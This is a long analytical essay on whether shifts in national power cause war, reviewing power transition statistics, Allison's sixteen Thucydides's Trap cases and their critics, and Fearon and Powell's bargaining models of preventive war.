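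Organski and Kugler found that overtaking matters only among contenders, but Houweling and Siccama found that it was associated with war among all the major powers, somewhat more strongly among those at the top. This makes Organski's explanation less convincing. If wars follow overtaking because a challenger wants to rewrite the rules of the system, it is not obvious why they should also follow when one lesser power passes another.

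### Before or after overtaking?

Organski first expected the challenger to attack before catching up, but in the 1980 test the wars began after the overtaking. In *Succession Crises in the Global Political System* (1983), William Thompson repeated the test with naval strength as the measure of power and found that the wars began before the overtaking. As Kim notes, Thompson studied trends in the main rivals' strength without a rigorous statistical analysis, so neither result is strong enough to refute the other.

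The findings that war comes before overtaking and that it comes after could both be correct. In discussing Thompson's work, Houweling and Siccama observe that a leading power's navy declines later than its economy. A challenger may therefore pass the dominant state in output some years before it does so in naval power, and a war between those dates would follow the economic overtaking but precede the naval one.

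Allies could have a similar effect. Kim and Morrow, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), argue that researchers must count allies' support as part of a state's capabilities, and that declining powers are likely to seek allies to make up for their losses. If they succeed, the real transition comes after the rising state has passed them in domestic strength. A researcher who looked only at output would date the transition too early, and might conclude that the challenger had waited until it was ahead when in fact the two sides were still about equal.

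Houweling and Siccama's own test cannot settle the dispute. They recorded whether an overtaking and a war occurred in the same period of about twenty years, so a war five years before the overtaking counts the same as one five years after.

In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) regarded the treatment of timing as one of the weakest parts of power transition research. They assessed the research by the standards of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought scientists could reasonably protect the core of a theory by revising its secondary claims if the revisions led to new predictions. He called research degenerating when its revisions only explained away failures. DiCicco and Levy judged the power transition programme progressive on the whole, citing its extension from one world hierarchy to many regional ones. But they saw signs of degeneration in its accounts of when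 these wars start, who starts them and what drives them. This is a serious criticism because a government would need these explanations to know when it was in danger and from whom.

### Does overtaking cause war, or war cause overtaking?

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reject almost every empirical claim of the theory. They conclude that power transitions are rare, seldom result from different rates of economic growth, and have usually been peaceful. They also argue that transitions result from wars more often than they cause them.

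The statistical results are compatible with most transitions having been peaceful. In Houweling and Siccama's data, the risk of war in an overtaking was 46%, twice the normal rate, but a small majority of overtakings were peaceful.

The argument that war causes transitions is more damaging, because a test that puts both events in the same twenty-year period could count a transition that resulted from a war as a cause of it. Houweling and Siccama partly avoid this problem for the world wars, since their periods end in 1914 and 1939, before the fighting could change the ranking. The problem remains for 1856 to 1875, when France and Germany both appear as states that experienced a transition and fought a war. Prussia's victories created the larger Germany, so military success produced part of the growth in power that the theory would treat as a cause of the war.

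Lebow and Valentino also dispute the motive. They find that rising and dominant states rarely fought each other, and that when they did, neither side was mainly trying to defend or revise the international order. They also deny that there has usually been a dominant state of the kind the theory needs, since no state has been able to arrange the system to suit itself for long at the other major powers' expense. If they are right, Organski's pyramid has no clear top, and many of the supposed challengers had no dominant state to challenge. Overtaking could still be linked to war, but through some other mechanism, perhaps a declining state's fear for its security.

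Houweling and Siccama conceded in 1992 that their correlations did not explain what people were fighting for, and that they knew of no study of how leaders in rising or declining states had described their own position. In *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* (1996), Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner tried to fill part of this gap by measuring a state's commitment to changing the status quo, using an extraordinary military build-up as the indicator. They predicted that war would be more likely when two rivals were at parity and the challenger's build-up exceeded the dominant state's. They tested this on major powers and on a group of minor powers, treating each region as a smaller hierarchy with its own leading state, and reported strong support in both groups.

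Comparing the two states' build-ups is better than looking at one state's weapons, but it does not show why the challenger is arming faster. Its leaders may want to overturn the order, or they may expect the stronger state to attack. Governments also tend to buy weapons when they think war is coming, so a build-up can be an early part of the war rather than evidence of its cause. The regional cases are probably the more valuable part of the study because they add wars beyond those between great powers. If parity is also dangerous between small neighbours, the pattern is less likely to be an accident of the two world wars.

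### How a war between two powers becomes a world war

Since the pattern that Houweling and Siccama found includes small wars as well as world wars, they suggest that overtaking makes war between two states more likely, and that the war is more likely to spread when power is widely dispersed among the major states, because no state is strong enough to stop it. Britain's share of major-power capabilities was lower in 1914 and 1939 than at any earlier time since 1816. In the crisis of 1875, by contrast, Britain and Russia warned Bismarck against expanding further at France's expense. In July 1914, Britain waited, afraid that promising support would encourage France and Russia and that refusing it would encourage Germany. This explanation fits the history well, but it is based on only two world wars.

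Kim and Morrow argue that power transitions cannot directly cause major wars, because no government starts a war that it expects to be long and bloody. On their account, a transition can set off a limited war, which then grows if linked disputes give other powers reasons to join. The First World War began with Austria's attack on Serbia and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland. Their premise may be too strong, since Britain and France declared war on Germany in 1939, when the previous long war was well within living memory. But the argument gives a good reason to prefer Houweling and Siccama's wider count of wars, because a test that includes only the largest wars selects its cases by their eventual size, which nobody could know when the fighting began.

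### How much the tests reveal about speed

Among pairs of states that were close in power, those whose ranking changed fought about twice as often as those whose ranking stayed the same. This is evidence that change matters, but not that faster change is more dangerous. Houweling and Siccama used power figures at five-year intervals and recorded only whether one state passed the other during a period, so a challenger that overtook its rival quickly is grouped with one that took two decades.

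They acknowledged this limitation. Because they used periods of about twenty years, they in effect counted any response to overtaking within twenty years as "immediate", and they had no general theory for judging whether this was right. Some governments might react early, others might take longer, and some might go to war only after several states had passed them. A test of this design would not detect whether a fast transition leaves too little time for a quarrel to develop or alarms the dominant state into acting early.

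Abrupt changes in a state's own growth may matter more than overtaking. Houweling and Siccama report Doran's research on what he called critical points: peaks, low points and places where a state's relative rise or decline begins to speed up or slow down. Among the strongest powers, 11 of the 20 cases with a critical point involved war, compared with none of the 16 without one. This is a sharper division than overtaking gave in the same set of powers, and it suggests that war may follow when leaders discover that the future will not resemble the recent past. But a peak is visible only once the decline has begun, so researchers can identify these points much more confidently than leaders could at the time. Going to war may also cause a country's power to peak.

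Kim found that, even before industrialisation, war was more likely when the two sides were equal in power, counting their allies. Alliances can change much faster than economies, and a treaty or defection can make two coalitions equal within a year. The risk of war may therefore not depend on gradual growth, although Kim did not compare sudden shifts with slow ones.

Newer methods could examine the question more directly. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter in an online course book, sets up a test that relates future shifts in the balance of power to the start of militarised disputes, with one observation for each pair of states in each year. These disputes are threats or uses of force that may fall well short of war. The design could distinguish large shifts from small ones, which a record of overtaking cannot. It would have many more cases, but most would involve minor clashes between states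 with no claim to lead the system. Using the shifts that actually happened also assumes that governments at the time could foresee them.

The tests are also limited by the pace of the historical cases. Organski and Kugler chose periods of about twenty years because they believed power took that long to shift, and they generally had no reason to choose shorter ones for industrialisation. In Houweling and Siccama's data, Germany passed Britain sometime between 1896 and 1914. If AI took a challenger from 80% to 120% of the dominant state's power in five years, researchers using these tests would have to put that in the same category as Germany's rise, although governments would have had much less time to notice it, debate it and adjust.

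## The Thucydides's Trap list of sixteen cases and its critics

Officials and journalists who discuss a war between the United States and China cite the sixteen cases behind Graham Allison's "Thucydides's Trap" more often than the statistical studies of parity and overtaking. Allison, a former assistant secretary of defence, set out the cases in his 2017 book *Destined for War*. His team at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs searched the past five hundred years for rivalries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. They found sixteen, of which twelve ended in war.

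The name comes from the Greek historian Thucydides, who wrote that the rise of Athens, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made the Peloponnesian War inevitable. Kennedy (2026), in *What Is the Thucydides Trap?*, dates the phrase to 2012. Allison made it famous, though the novelist Herman Wouk had used a very similar phrase in a 1980 lecture about the Cold War.

### Making the list

Allison's team describe their method in the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*. They started with broad histories, such as A. J. P. Taylor's study of nineteenth-century Europe, and with surveys by political scientists, including Jack Levy. They noted every rivalry between major rising and ruling powers that these authors identified, then compared the descriptions with leading specialist accounts of each case. Where historians differed significantly, the team followed *The New Cambridge Modern History* to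 avoid offering their own interpretations.

"Rising" and "ruling" therefore have no numerical definition. The team used the words as historians conventionally do, and looked for rapid shifts in relative economic and military strength. A ruling power could lead one region, as the Habsburgs did in sixteenth-century Europe, or one domain, as Britain did at sea. This is a much looser standard than Organski's, in which the dominant state leads the whole international order. The team defined war more exactly, as a military conflict that kills at least 1,000 people a year.

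The table gives the sixteen cases from the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*.

| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No war |
| Early 16th century | France | Habsburgs | Habsburg–Valois Wars, 1519–59 |
| 16th and 17th centuries | Habsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Ottoman–Habsburg wars, at intervals 1526–1699 |
| Early 17th century | Habsburgs | Sweden | Thirty Years' War (Swedish part, 1630–48) |
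| Mid to late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | Anglo-Dutch Wars, 1652–74 |
| Late 17th to mid-18th century | France | Great Britain | Four wars, 1689–1763 |
| Late 18th and early 19th centuries | Great Britain | France | French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars, 1792–1815 |
| Mid-19th century | France (on land), Britain (at sea) | Russia | Crimean War, 1853–56 |
| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | Franco-Prussian War, 1870–71 |
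| Late 19th and early 20th centuries | China and Russia | Japan | Wars of 1894–95 and 1904–05 |
| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | No war |
| Early 20th century | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | First World War, 1914–18 |
| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France, Britain | Germany | Second World War, 1939–45 |
| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | Second World War, 1941–45 |
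| 1940s to 1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No war |
| 1990s to present | Britain and France | Germany | No war |

### Twelve out of sixteen

Twelve wars in sixteen cases is 75%. If the sixteen were a random sample of independent rivalries, Wilson's method, a standard way of putting an interval around a proportion from a small sample, would show how precise that figure is. With *p* as the observed proportion, *n* as the number of cases and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are

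(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Twelve of the sixteen cases ended in war. Even on the generous assumptions that the cases are independent and share the same risk of war, the 95% confidence interval for that risk runs from about 51%, barely above even, to about 90%.

Hanania (2021), in the critique *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, accepts that twelve wars in sixteen cases would pass conventional tests of significance if the method were sound. The result passes only narrowly, and only on a one-sided test. If every rivalry had an even chance of war, twelve or more of the sixteen would end in war about 3.8% of the time. A two-sided test, which also counts equally lopsided results in the peaceful direction, gives 7.7%, above the usual 5% threshold.

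Allison's team chose the sixteen cases by hand, not at random, and the list has changed. A review of *Destined for War* points out that Allison cited eleven wars in fifteen cases from 2012 to 2014, and twelve in sixteen from 2015. According to Hanania, the project's website lists fourteen more cases under consideration, only seven of which ended in war. Adding them all would give 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63%, with an interval of about 46% to 78%. Hanania argues that nobody can say which cases belong without clearer definitions, not that Allison should add these fourteen.

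The cases are also not independent. The Second World War appears twice, once for Germany and once for Japan. Germany is the rising power in four cases, and Britain or France takes part in ten. In 1525 the French king sought an alliance with the Ottoman sultan against the Habsburg emperor Charles V, so the second and third cases are partly the same struggle. Wilson's formula assumes the cases are independent, so it understates the uncertainty.

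The most serious problem with the list is that it leaves out some peaceful cases. Historians write mostly about rivalries in which something happened, so a country that passes another in wealth without either government treating it as a threat may never appear in a history of great-power conflict. China has passed Russia, Britain, France and Japan in total output without fighting any of them over it, and the list includes none of these cases. Adding eight peaceful cases would lower the share of wars from 75% to 50%.

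Hanania compares Allison's method to picking out the most aggressive men in a bar, counting how often they fight, and using the result to predict whether any two strong men will fight. A rising country enters the list only if it "threatened to displace" another, which depends partly on what its leaders want. If China had grown rich as Japan did after 1945, without becoming more assertive militarily, Allison would have no case to record. The 75% figure is therefore at best an estimate of how often serious antagonists fight, and it leaves open whether two countries need to become antagonists.

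The list has no comparison group, so it cannot show that a rising power makes war more likely. Some of its periods are so long that a war was likely anyway. The Ottoman and Habsburg empires, neighbours with a disputed frontier, had almost two centuries in which to fight at least one war that killed 1,000 people in a year.

The Belfer Center answers the charge of selection bias by saying that Allison's team sought every case since 1500. It cites a handbook of political methodology for the point that standard selection bias does not arise when researchers study "the entire universe of cases". This is correct if the universe has a clear boundary, but here the boundary depends on judgements about which powers were threatening, made by historians who knew how each rivalry ended. The team are also still looking for more cases, although they say that these include regional contests and rivalries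 among lesser powers.

Allison also answered his critics in "Seven Straw Men", an appendix to the book. The fifth is the complaint that his data set is too small to support claims about laws or regularities. Hanania reports that Allison agreed, and replied that he wanted to explore a phenomenon, not to propose "iron laws". But Allison had also written in the *Atlantic* that "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not", a claim about probability that needs the statistical support he says he was not trying to provide.

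### Who was rising, and who started the war?

Several labels in the table look doubtful. The table lists Britain and France as the ruling powers that Germany displaced after 1990, when the United States was far stronger than any of them. Hanania adds that the three European countries were allies in NATO and the European Union, and asks why this case counts when the American replacement of France in Indochina does not. The table also lists Russia as the rising power before the Crimean War, yet by the Belfer Center's own account, the war exposed the weakness behind Russia's rise. Japan in 1941 was rising against the United States, which had a much larger economy.

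The First World War is harder to classify than the table suggests. The table lists Germany as the rising power and Britain as the ruling one. But the Belfer Center also describes German leaders who expected Russia's army to outnumber theirs by three to one by 1917, and who wanted to fight while they could still win. On that account, Germany was acting as a declining power with a motive for preventive war. The Belfer Center calls this a second Thucydidean rivalry, alongside the one with Britain. The second rivalry may be good history, but it gives the Center two chances to fit the same war to the pattern.

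Allison's team generally defends its choices by saying that it followed leading historians and that scholars have no agreed measure of national power. Scholars do lack such a measure, as the disagreements over China's present position show. But historians do not share a definition of "rising", and if leadership in any region or domain counts, one of two rivals will nearly always be gaining somewhere. Hanania compares this freedom to the practices that led to psychology's replication crisis, in which researchers who could choose their measures after seeing the data tended to find what they expected. Many psychologists now publish their definitions and methods before collecting data. Allison's team could similarly have set a threshold for a "rapid shift" before choosing cases.

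Many of the twelve wars also began with a conflict involving a third party. In 1914 Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. The Crimean War began between Russia and the Ottoman Empire, and Britain and France joined after the Russians destroyed an Ottoman fleet. Japan and China went to war in 1894 after a rebellion in Korea drew in troops from both. The Belfer Center replies that Germany's rivalries with Britain and Russia turned the regional conflict of 1914 into a continental one. This resembles Kim and Morrow's argument that power transitions make small wars grow. The reply is reasonable, but it claims less than the book's title, because it depends on a conflict involving a third party to start the war.

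*Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* goes further and argues that alliances explain the Peloponnesian War better than the rise of Athens does. Athens coerced its allies into an empire, which alarmed Sparta, and the war was between two blocs. The two explanations overlap, since acquiring an empire is one way for a city to rise. But if alliances matter most, a dispute between China and an American ally is a more urgent concern today than the ratio of Chinese to American output.

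### Dynasties and religion

Some of the early cases have little in common with economic competition. Charles V became France's great rival by inheriting territory and then winning the election for Holy Roman emperor in 1519. The War of the Spanish Succession was over who would take the Spanish throne. King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden presented himself as the champion of the Protestants against a Catholic empire when he entered the Thirty Years' War.

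The Belfer Center replies that Gustavus of Sweden's main motive was security and that he used religion to raise money. The Charles V case could be defended in a similar way, because marriages and elections were a normal way for a sixteenth-century ruler to gain power, and the French king feared Charles's power however he had gained it. These answers make it easier to call the wars reactions to a shift in power, but they also make the cases a poorer guide to China, whose rise comes from production and takes decades.

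The team did not treat dynastic wars consistently. Portugal fought Castile, the core of the future Spain, from 1475 to 1479, shortly before the first case on the list. The team explain in a footnote that they do not regard this war as an instance of the trap because Portugal's king was trying to acquire Castile as an inheritance, so Portugal and Spain count as a peaceful case. The same reasoning would seem to exclude the War of the Spanish Succession, which the team do count. Including the war with Castile would have raised Allison's total to thirteen wars in sixteen cases, so the inconsistency looks more like the result of case-by-case judgement than an attempt to inflate the figure.

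### What Thucydides wrote

Classicists and others who know the Greek text have been at least as critical as the political scientists. In *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017), a hostile review for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the China scholar Arthur Waldron complains that Allison's index omits Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian, two eminent classicists who he says had long ago shown that the text contains no such trap. Kagan argued that Athenian power had not been growing in the years before the crisis that led to war. If he was right, the theory does not fit the Peloponnesian War, its original case.

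Much depends on how one sentence in Thucydides is read. The Strategist's *The Thucydides Trap ... or a trap for young players* (2017) argues that Allison should have checked whether Thucydides wrote, and meant, that the war was "inevitable". The Greek verb is closer to "compelled", and some translators write that fear forced the Spartans to fight. People can feel forced into a decision that others in their position would have avoided. Thucydides describes a debate in which a Spartan king argued for patience, and Sparta sent several embassies to Athens after voting that the Athenians had broken the peace. Platias and Trigkas, in *Unravelling the Thucydides’ Trap*, also attribute the phrase to misreadings of the text, and their subtitle asks whether the war was an accidental escalation or a choice.

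Others doubt Thucydides as well as Allison. *Can the United States and China avoid A Thucydides Trap?*, published by E-International Relations, says Thucydides may have explained the Peloponnesian War wrongly, since he gives little support for his most famous claims. The essay also compares relying on him to practising medicine from the writings of Hippocrates.

Allison mainly replies that he does not think such wars are inevitable. As Kennedy notes, he presents the trap as a warning that conflict becomes more likely, and four of his own cases ended peacefully. McKinney (2017), in *Straw Men and the Thucydides Trap*, concedes that Allison's interpretation of Thucydides has problems but finds Waldron's review superficial, which was also Waldron's criticism of the book. The war between Athens and Sparta is not among the sixteen cases, so the share that ended in war would still be 75% even if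 Allison were entirely wrong about it.

### Where East Asia is missing

The list of sixteen cases contains little Asian history, although people use it to predict China's behaviour. Only two cases involve an East Asian power, and in both the rising power is Japan after it had begun to industrialise. China appears once, as the ruling power that Japan defeated in 1894–95. No case comes from the centuries when China was the leading state in its region.

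The Belfer Center acknowledges that most of its cases come from Europe after 1648. It justifies the list's starting date by following Levy, who like many historians dates the modern system of states to the end of the fifteenth century. That system was European at first, so the starting date largely limited the list to Europe. The team has said the project's second phase will look for regional contests, which could add more cases from Asia.

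It is unclear which way the total would move. A longer list would gain some wars, since Japan invaded Korea in 1592 aiming to conquer China, and the Manchus conquered China in the following century. It might also gain long peaceful periods, such as those between China and Korea, if the researchers had a rule for recording relationships in which a weaker state accepted its position. Allison's method lacks such a rule, but power transition theory has one, at least in principle, because it treats acceptance of the existing order as a reason for peace.

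### The New York University replication

Students and faculty at New York University's Graduate School of Arts and Science (NYU GSAS) have tried to reproduce the list. They used the same question, hypothesis, variables, method and literature as Allison's team, and found 21 cases. They published their results on a website, last updated in September 2025, and their choice of cases has not been peer reviewed.

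Two groups asked the same question of the same books, and one found 16 cases and the other 21. The difference supports Hanania's complaint that the definitions leave too much to the judgment of the person applying them.

The two groups are closer on the share of cases that ended in war. Researchers at NYU GSAS removed three cases that they attributed mainly to dynastic or religious rivalry (the Habsburgs against France, England against the Habsburgs and France, and Britain against France). Of the remaining 18, twelve ended in war, or 67%. The Wilson interval is about 44% to 84%, which includes an even chance. They also removed the two comparable cases from Allison's list, leaving ten wars in 14 cases, or 71%. They kept Sweden's part in the Thirty Years' War and the wars between the Ottomans and the Habsburgs, though both had a strong religious side. Removing those from Allison's list too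 would leave eight wars in twelve cases, or 67%.

Agreement between the two groups is weak confirmation, because a replication that uses the same books will miss whatever those books leave out. If historians tend to neglect peaceful transitions, both lists will overstate how often transitions lead to war.

The New York researchers warn against reading 67% as the chance of war between the United States and China. Only two of their cases belong to the rules-based order of recent decades, and neither led to direct war. Allison's list also has only two cases since 1945, the Cold War and the rise of reunified Germany, and neither of those led to direct war. Hanania finds one war in seven cases when he combines Allison's cases and other candidates from the second half of the twentieth century onwards. He thinks time is the most important variable Allison leaves out, since nuclear weapons, greater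 wealth, satellite imagery and faster communication between leaders have all appeared since most of these wars.

This criticism is strong, but two peaceful cases cannot prove that the danger has gone. With no wars in two cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the probability of war runs from 0% to about 66%. The reasons those rivalries stayed peaceful, such as nuclear deterrence in the Cold War, are better evidence than the number of cases.

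### Beside power transition research

Power transition researchers use a fixed parity band, and Houweling and Siccama also counted pairs of major powers without an overtaking, so they could compare the rate of war in those pairs with the 46% they found for overtakings. Allison's 75% has no such baseline. Some of the difference between the two figures probably comes from his selection of dramatic rivalries, though the periods and definitions also differ.

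Applying a fixed threshold to the figures in the case file would rearrange the list. Between 1860 and 1913, Germany's share of world manufacturing rose from 24% of Britain's to 109%, so the First World War falls inside the parity band, after Germany had overtaken Britain. Prussia's population grew from a third of France's in 1820 to nearly four-fifths in 1870, and Prussia overtook France in iron and steel in the decade before their war. Both cases fit the theory well on these measures.

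The Anglo-American case fits less neatly. Allison's team place it in the early twentieth century, but by their own account American GDP had passed Britain's in the early 1870s, so a power transition theorist using national output would date the overtaking about thirty years earlier. Whether the Cold War involved an overtaking also depends on the measure. The Soviet economy never caught up with the American one, so on output there was no overtaking and the theory did not predict a war. But the Soviet Union moved ahead in military spending and steel in the early 1970s, and no war followed.

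Allison also does not separate rising powers that wanted a new order from those satisfied with the existing one. Reunified Germany built its influence through European institutions and kept its armed forces small. A theorist who thinks war requires a dissatisfied challenger would not expect one in this case, so the peaceful outcome is not evidence that the trap can be escaped.

The list also includes two unusually fast shifts in power, which are relevant if AI could speed up such shifts. When Hitler became chancellor in 1933, France and Britain together spent twice as much on defence as Germany. By 1937 Germany was spending twice as much as the two combined. If the ratio changed at a steady rate, German spending rose from 80% to 120% of the British and French total in about fourteen months. The British and French governments were slow to recognise the danger, and war came in 1939. The other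 fast shift followed Columbus's voyage of 1492, which the Belfer Center says changed the balance between Spain and Portugal "almost overnight". Spain and Portugal settled their dispute by treaty in 1494.

One of the two cases ended in war and the other in peace, so they are weak evidence on whether speed is dangerous in itself. Military spending is also only one part of national power, and Germany was rearming from a level that the Treaty of Versailles had kept artificially low. The full list does not help either, because Allison's team use rapid shifts in power as their explanatory variable but do not measure how rapid each shift was.

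### A phrase in diplomacy

Hanania searched Google Scholar for academic works that mention both China and the "Thucydides Trap" and found no more than seven a year up to 2012, 23 in 2013 and more than 500 in 2019. Allison briefed National Security Council staff at the White House in April 2017, and the former national security adviser H. R. McMaster and former defence secretary James Mattis also took up the idea. Allison includes accommodating China among his options and does not recommend confrontation, but Hanania finds that nearly all the prominent analysts who accept Allison's framing favour a harder line. He thinks the framing appeals to them because it assumes a rivalry that they would otherwise have to justify.

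China's president, Xi Jinping, has used the same phrase to argue for the opposite policy since at least 2014, according to The Straits Times' *What is the Thucydides Trap and why did Xi raise it*. In Seattle in 2015 he said that there was no such trap, but that major powers might create one for themselves if they repeatedly miscalculated strategically. He raised it again with Joe Biden in Peru in November 2024.

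On 14 May 2026, Xi opened his summit with Donald Trump in Beijing by asking whether the two countries could "overcome the Thucydides trap" and create a new kind of relationship between major powers, as NDTV's *Xi Aims To Overcome 'Thucydides Trap' In Talks With Trump* reported. CNA's *Xi's 'Thucydides' Trap' warning during summit with Trump revives debate* quotes Allison as saying that both leaders wanted to avoid the trap, and that continuing on the present course would mean "history as usual", a catastrophic war. Xi also announced that he and Trump had agreed to build a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", which Allison called a step in the right direction. When Xi visited Washington in September, he said that the trap could be overcome. Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, thought this might be the most consequential sentence of the visit.

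Public uses of the phrase "Thucydides's Trap" usually omit Allison's qualifications. The Straits Times described Allison as claiming that conflict "inevitably follows" when a rising power challenges an established one. Yu (2026), a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, attacks the same version, calling the trap one of the most overhyped clichés in geopolitics. Allison does not claim that conflict is inevitable, although the title *Destined for War* makes it easy to think so.

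Xi probably has practical reasons for using an American professor's phrase. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is US War With China Inevitable?* suggests that the phrase lets him address Trump in terms that Americans understand and that carry the prestige of Western scholarship. The Straits Times adds that it frames the relationship as larger than quarrels over trade or Taiwan and presents China as a superpower equal to the United States.

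## Why a shift in power can make bargaining fail

The statistical tests and Allison's list both show that rising powers have often ended up at war, but neither explains why two governments that can see a shift in power coming do not settle their differences first. Bargaining models of war are meant to explain this. In them, two states negotiate over something they both want, and either can fight instead.

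### Fearon's puzzle

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war destroys lives and resources whoever wins. Both sides would therefore have been better off agreeing on the final outcome without fighting. An explanation of war between rational governments has to identify what prevented such an agreement.

His example is two people dividing $100. Either can "go to war", which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. The same holds when power is unequal. If one side has a probability *p* of winning a prize worth 1, and war costs that side *a* and the other side *b*, both prefer any division that gives the first side between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. A stronger state gets a larger share, but there is still a range of bargains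 both sides prefer to war as long as fighting costs something.

If a challenger's chances of winning a war improve, the division of benefits could shift in its favour without a war. This is a problem for any theory in which a shift in power is enough to cause war.

Fearon found three ways in which rational governments might still fail to agree. First, each may know something about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and have reason to bluff. If both people in the example were certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Second, they may not trust each other to keep an agreement. Third, the prize may be impossible to divide, though he thought this rare because governments can usually add money or other issues to a deal. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that indivisibility is really a problem of trust. Two states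 could draw lots for a prize they cannot divide, with the same odds as in a war and none of the destruction, but the loser might refuse to hand it over.

### A promise that the stronger state would break

Powell thinks researchers have relied too heavily on missing information to explain war. If governments fought only because they misjudged each other, they should become less likely to fight as they learned more. But after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, British leaders grew more confident that they understood his aims, and concluded that they would rather fight than satisfy them. Long civil wars are also hard to explain this way, because after several years the two sides know each other's strength well. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

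A shift in power can make bargaining fail because a rising state cannot bind itself to the terms it offers while it is weak. Its leaders want to avoid a war before they are strong, so they offer the declining state a generous share of the benefits for decades to come. Once they are strong, they can threaten to fight for new terms, and no court or world government can hold them to the old ones. The declining state's leaders foresee this and may choose to fight while their chances are still good, although both sides would have preferred the original deal if it had been binding. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both governments want a guarantee but know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

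This is the commitment problem, and it can arise even when neither government is aggressive or mistaken about the other. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it expects no invasion. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing strength. Even without attacking them, a stronger Russia could have pressed its interests in the Balkans much harder, which Austrian leaders thought might break up their empire. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so it was hardly worth proposing. Still, Fearon doubts that the preventive motive alone produced the First World War. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war with Russia, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

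A rising state can make a bargain possible by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the older European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains, which reduced their reason to attack it. This works only if the sources of power can be handed over, and a productive economy is much harder to share than a province.

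### The condition for war

A simple version of the model shows how large a shift has to be. Two states divide a prize worth 1 every year. The discount factor, *d*, is how much a government values a benefit of 1 that arrives next year, so *d* = 0.95 means that it counts next year's benefits at 95% of this year's. The whole stream of prizes is worth

1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *d*),

which is 20 when *d* is 0.95. War permanently destroys a share *c* of the prize and gives the winner everything that is left, for good. The rising state's chance of winning is *p* this year and *p*′ from next year onwards.

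If the declining state attacks now, it can expect

(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *d*).

If it keeps the peace, the most it can receive this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year, the rising state could get *p*′(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *d*) by fighting, so it will not accept less, whatever it promised earlier. The best peace that the declining state can count on is therefore worth

1 + *d* × [1 − *p*′(1 − *c*)] ÷ (1 − *d*).

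War is better for the declining state when the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) and rearranging gives the condition

*d* × *p*′ − *p* > *c* ÷ (1 − *c*).

The left side measures how far power is about to shift, and the right side measures how much war destroys relative to what survives. Under Powell's more general condition, bargaining fails when the yearly increase in what one side can secure by force is larger than the value that both sides save by not fighting. Putting the payoffs above into his condition gives the same formula.

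Suppose *d* is 0.95 and war destroys a fifth of the prize, so *c* is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.25. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.5 within a year, the left side is 0.175, which is below the threshold, so a peaceful deal is possible. Attacking is worth 11.2 to the declining state, and the best credible peace is worth 12.4. If the rising state's chance goes to 0.7 instead, the left side is 0.365, which is above the threshold. The best credible peace is then worth only 9.4, less than the 11.2 from attacking, so the declining state attacks.

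The threshold depends heavily on how destructive war is. It is 0.11 if war destroys a tenth of the prize, 0.43 if it destroys three-tenths, and 1 if it destroys half, which no change in the odds can reach. This makes the sceptic's point about nuclear weapons more precise. If war would destroy most of the prize, the declining state would always prefer some peaceful deal to war, however fast its rival is rising.

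The model also assumes that the outcome of a war is permanent. Organski and Kugler found that defeated countries made up their losses in less than twenty years. If so, victory only delays the shift in power, and the declining state has a weaker motive for preventive war than the formula implies.

### How slow is slow enough?

Spreading a shift over more time may seem to make it safe. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.5 in the first year and from 0.5 to 0.7 in the second, the left side of the inequality is 0.175 and then 0.165, both below the threshold of 0.25.

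But a government that looks two years ahead would still attack. Even if it received the whole prize in both years, it would then face a rival with a 70% chance of winning, and the peace would be worth only 9.9 to it, against 11.2 for attacking at once. For a shift that takes *n* years, the same algebra gives

*d*ⁿ × *p*ₙ − *p*₀ > *c* ÷ (1 − *c*),

where *p*₀ is the rising state's chance of winning at the start and *p*ₙ its chance at the end. The table applies this to a steady rise from 0.3 to 0.7, with the same values of *d* and *c* as before.

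| Years the rise takes | Left side | Result (threshold 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.365 | War |
| 2 | 0.332 | War |
| 4 | 0.270 | War |
| 5 | 0.242 | Peaceful deal possible |
| 10 | 0.119 | Peaceful deal possible |

Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, studied power shifts lasting any number of periods and found that relatively slow but persistent ones can also cause preventive war. He presents this result as a link between bargaining models and power transition theory, which deals with changes that take decades.

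A slower shift is safer in this version of the model only because governments care less about distant losses. If they valued next year's benefits at 99% of this year's, the rise in the table would have to take about 24 years to be safe. If they did not discount the future at all, only the total shift would matter, not its speed. With *c* at 0.2, the threshold is 0.25, so a total shift of less than 25 percentage points would never meet the condition.

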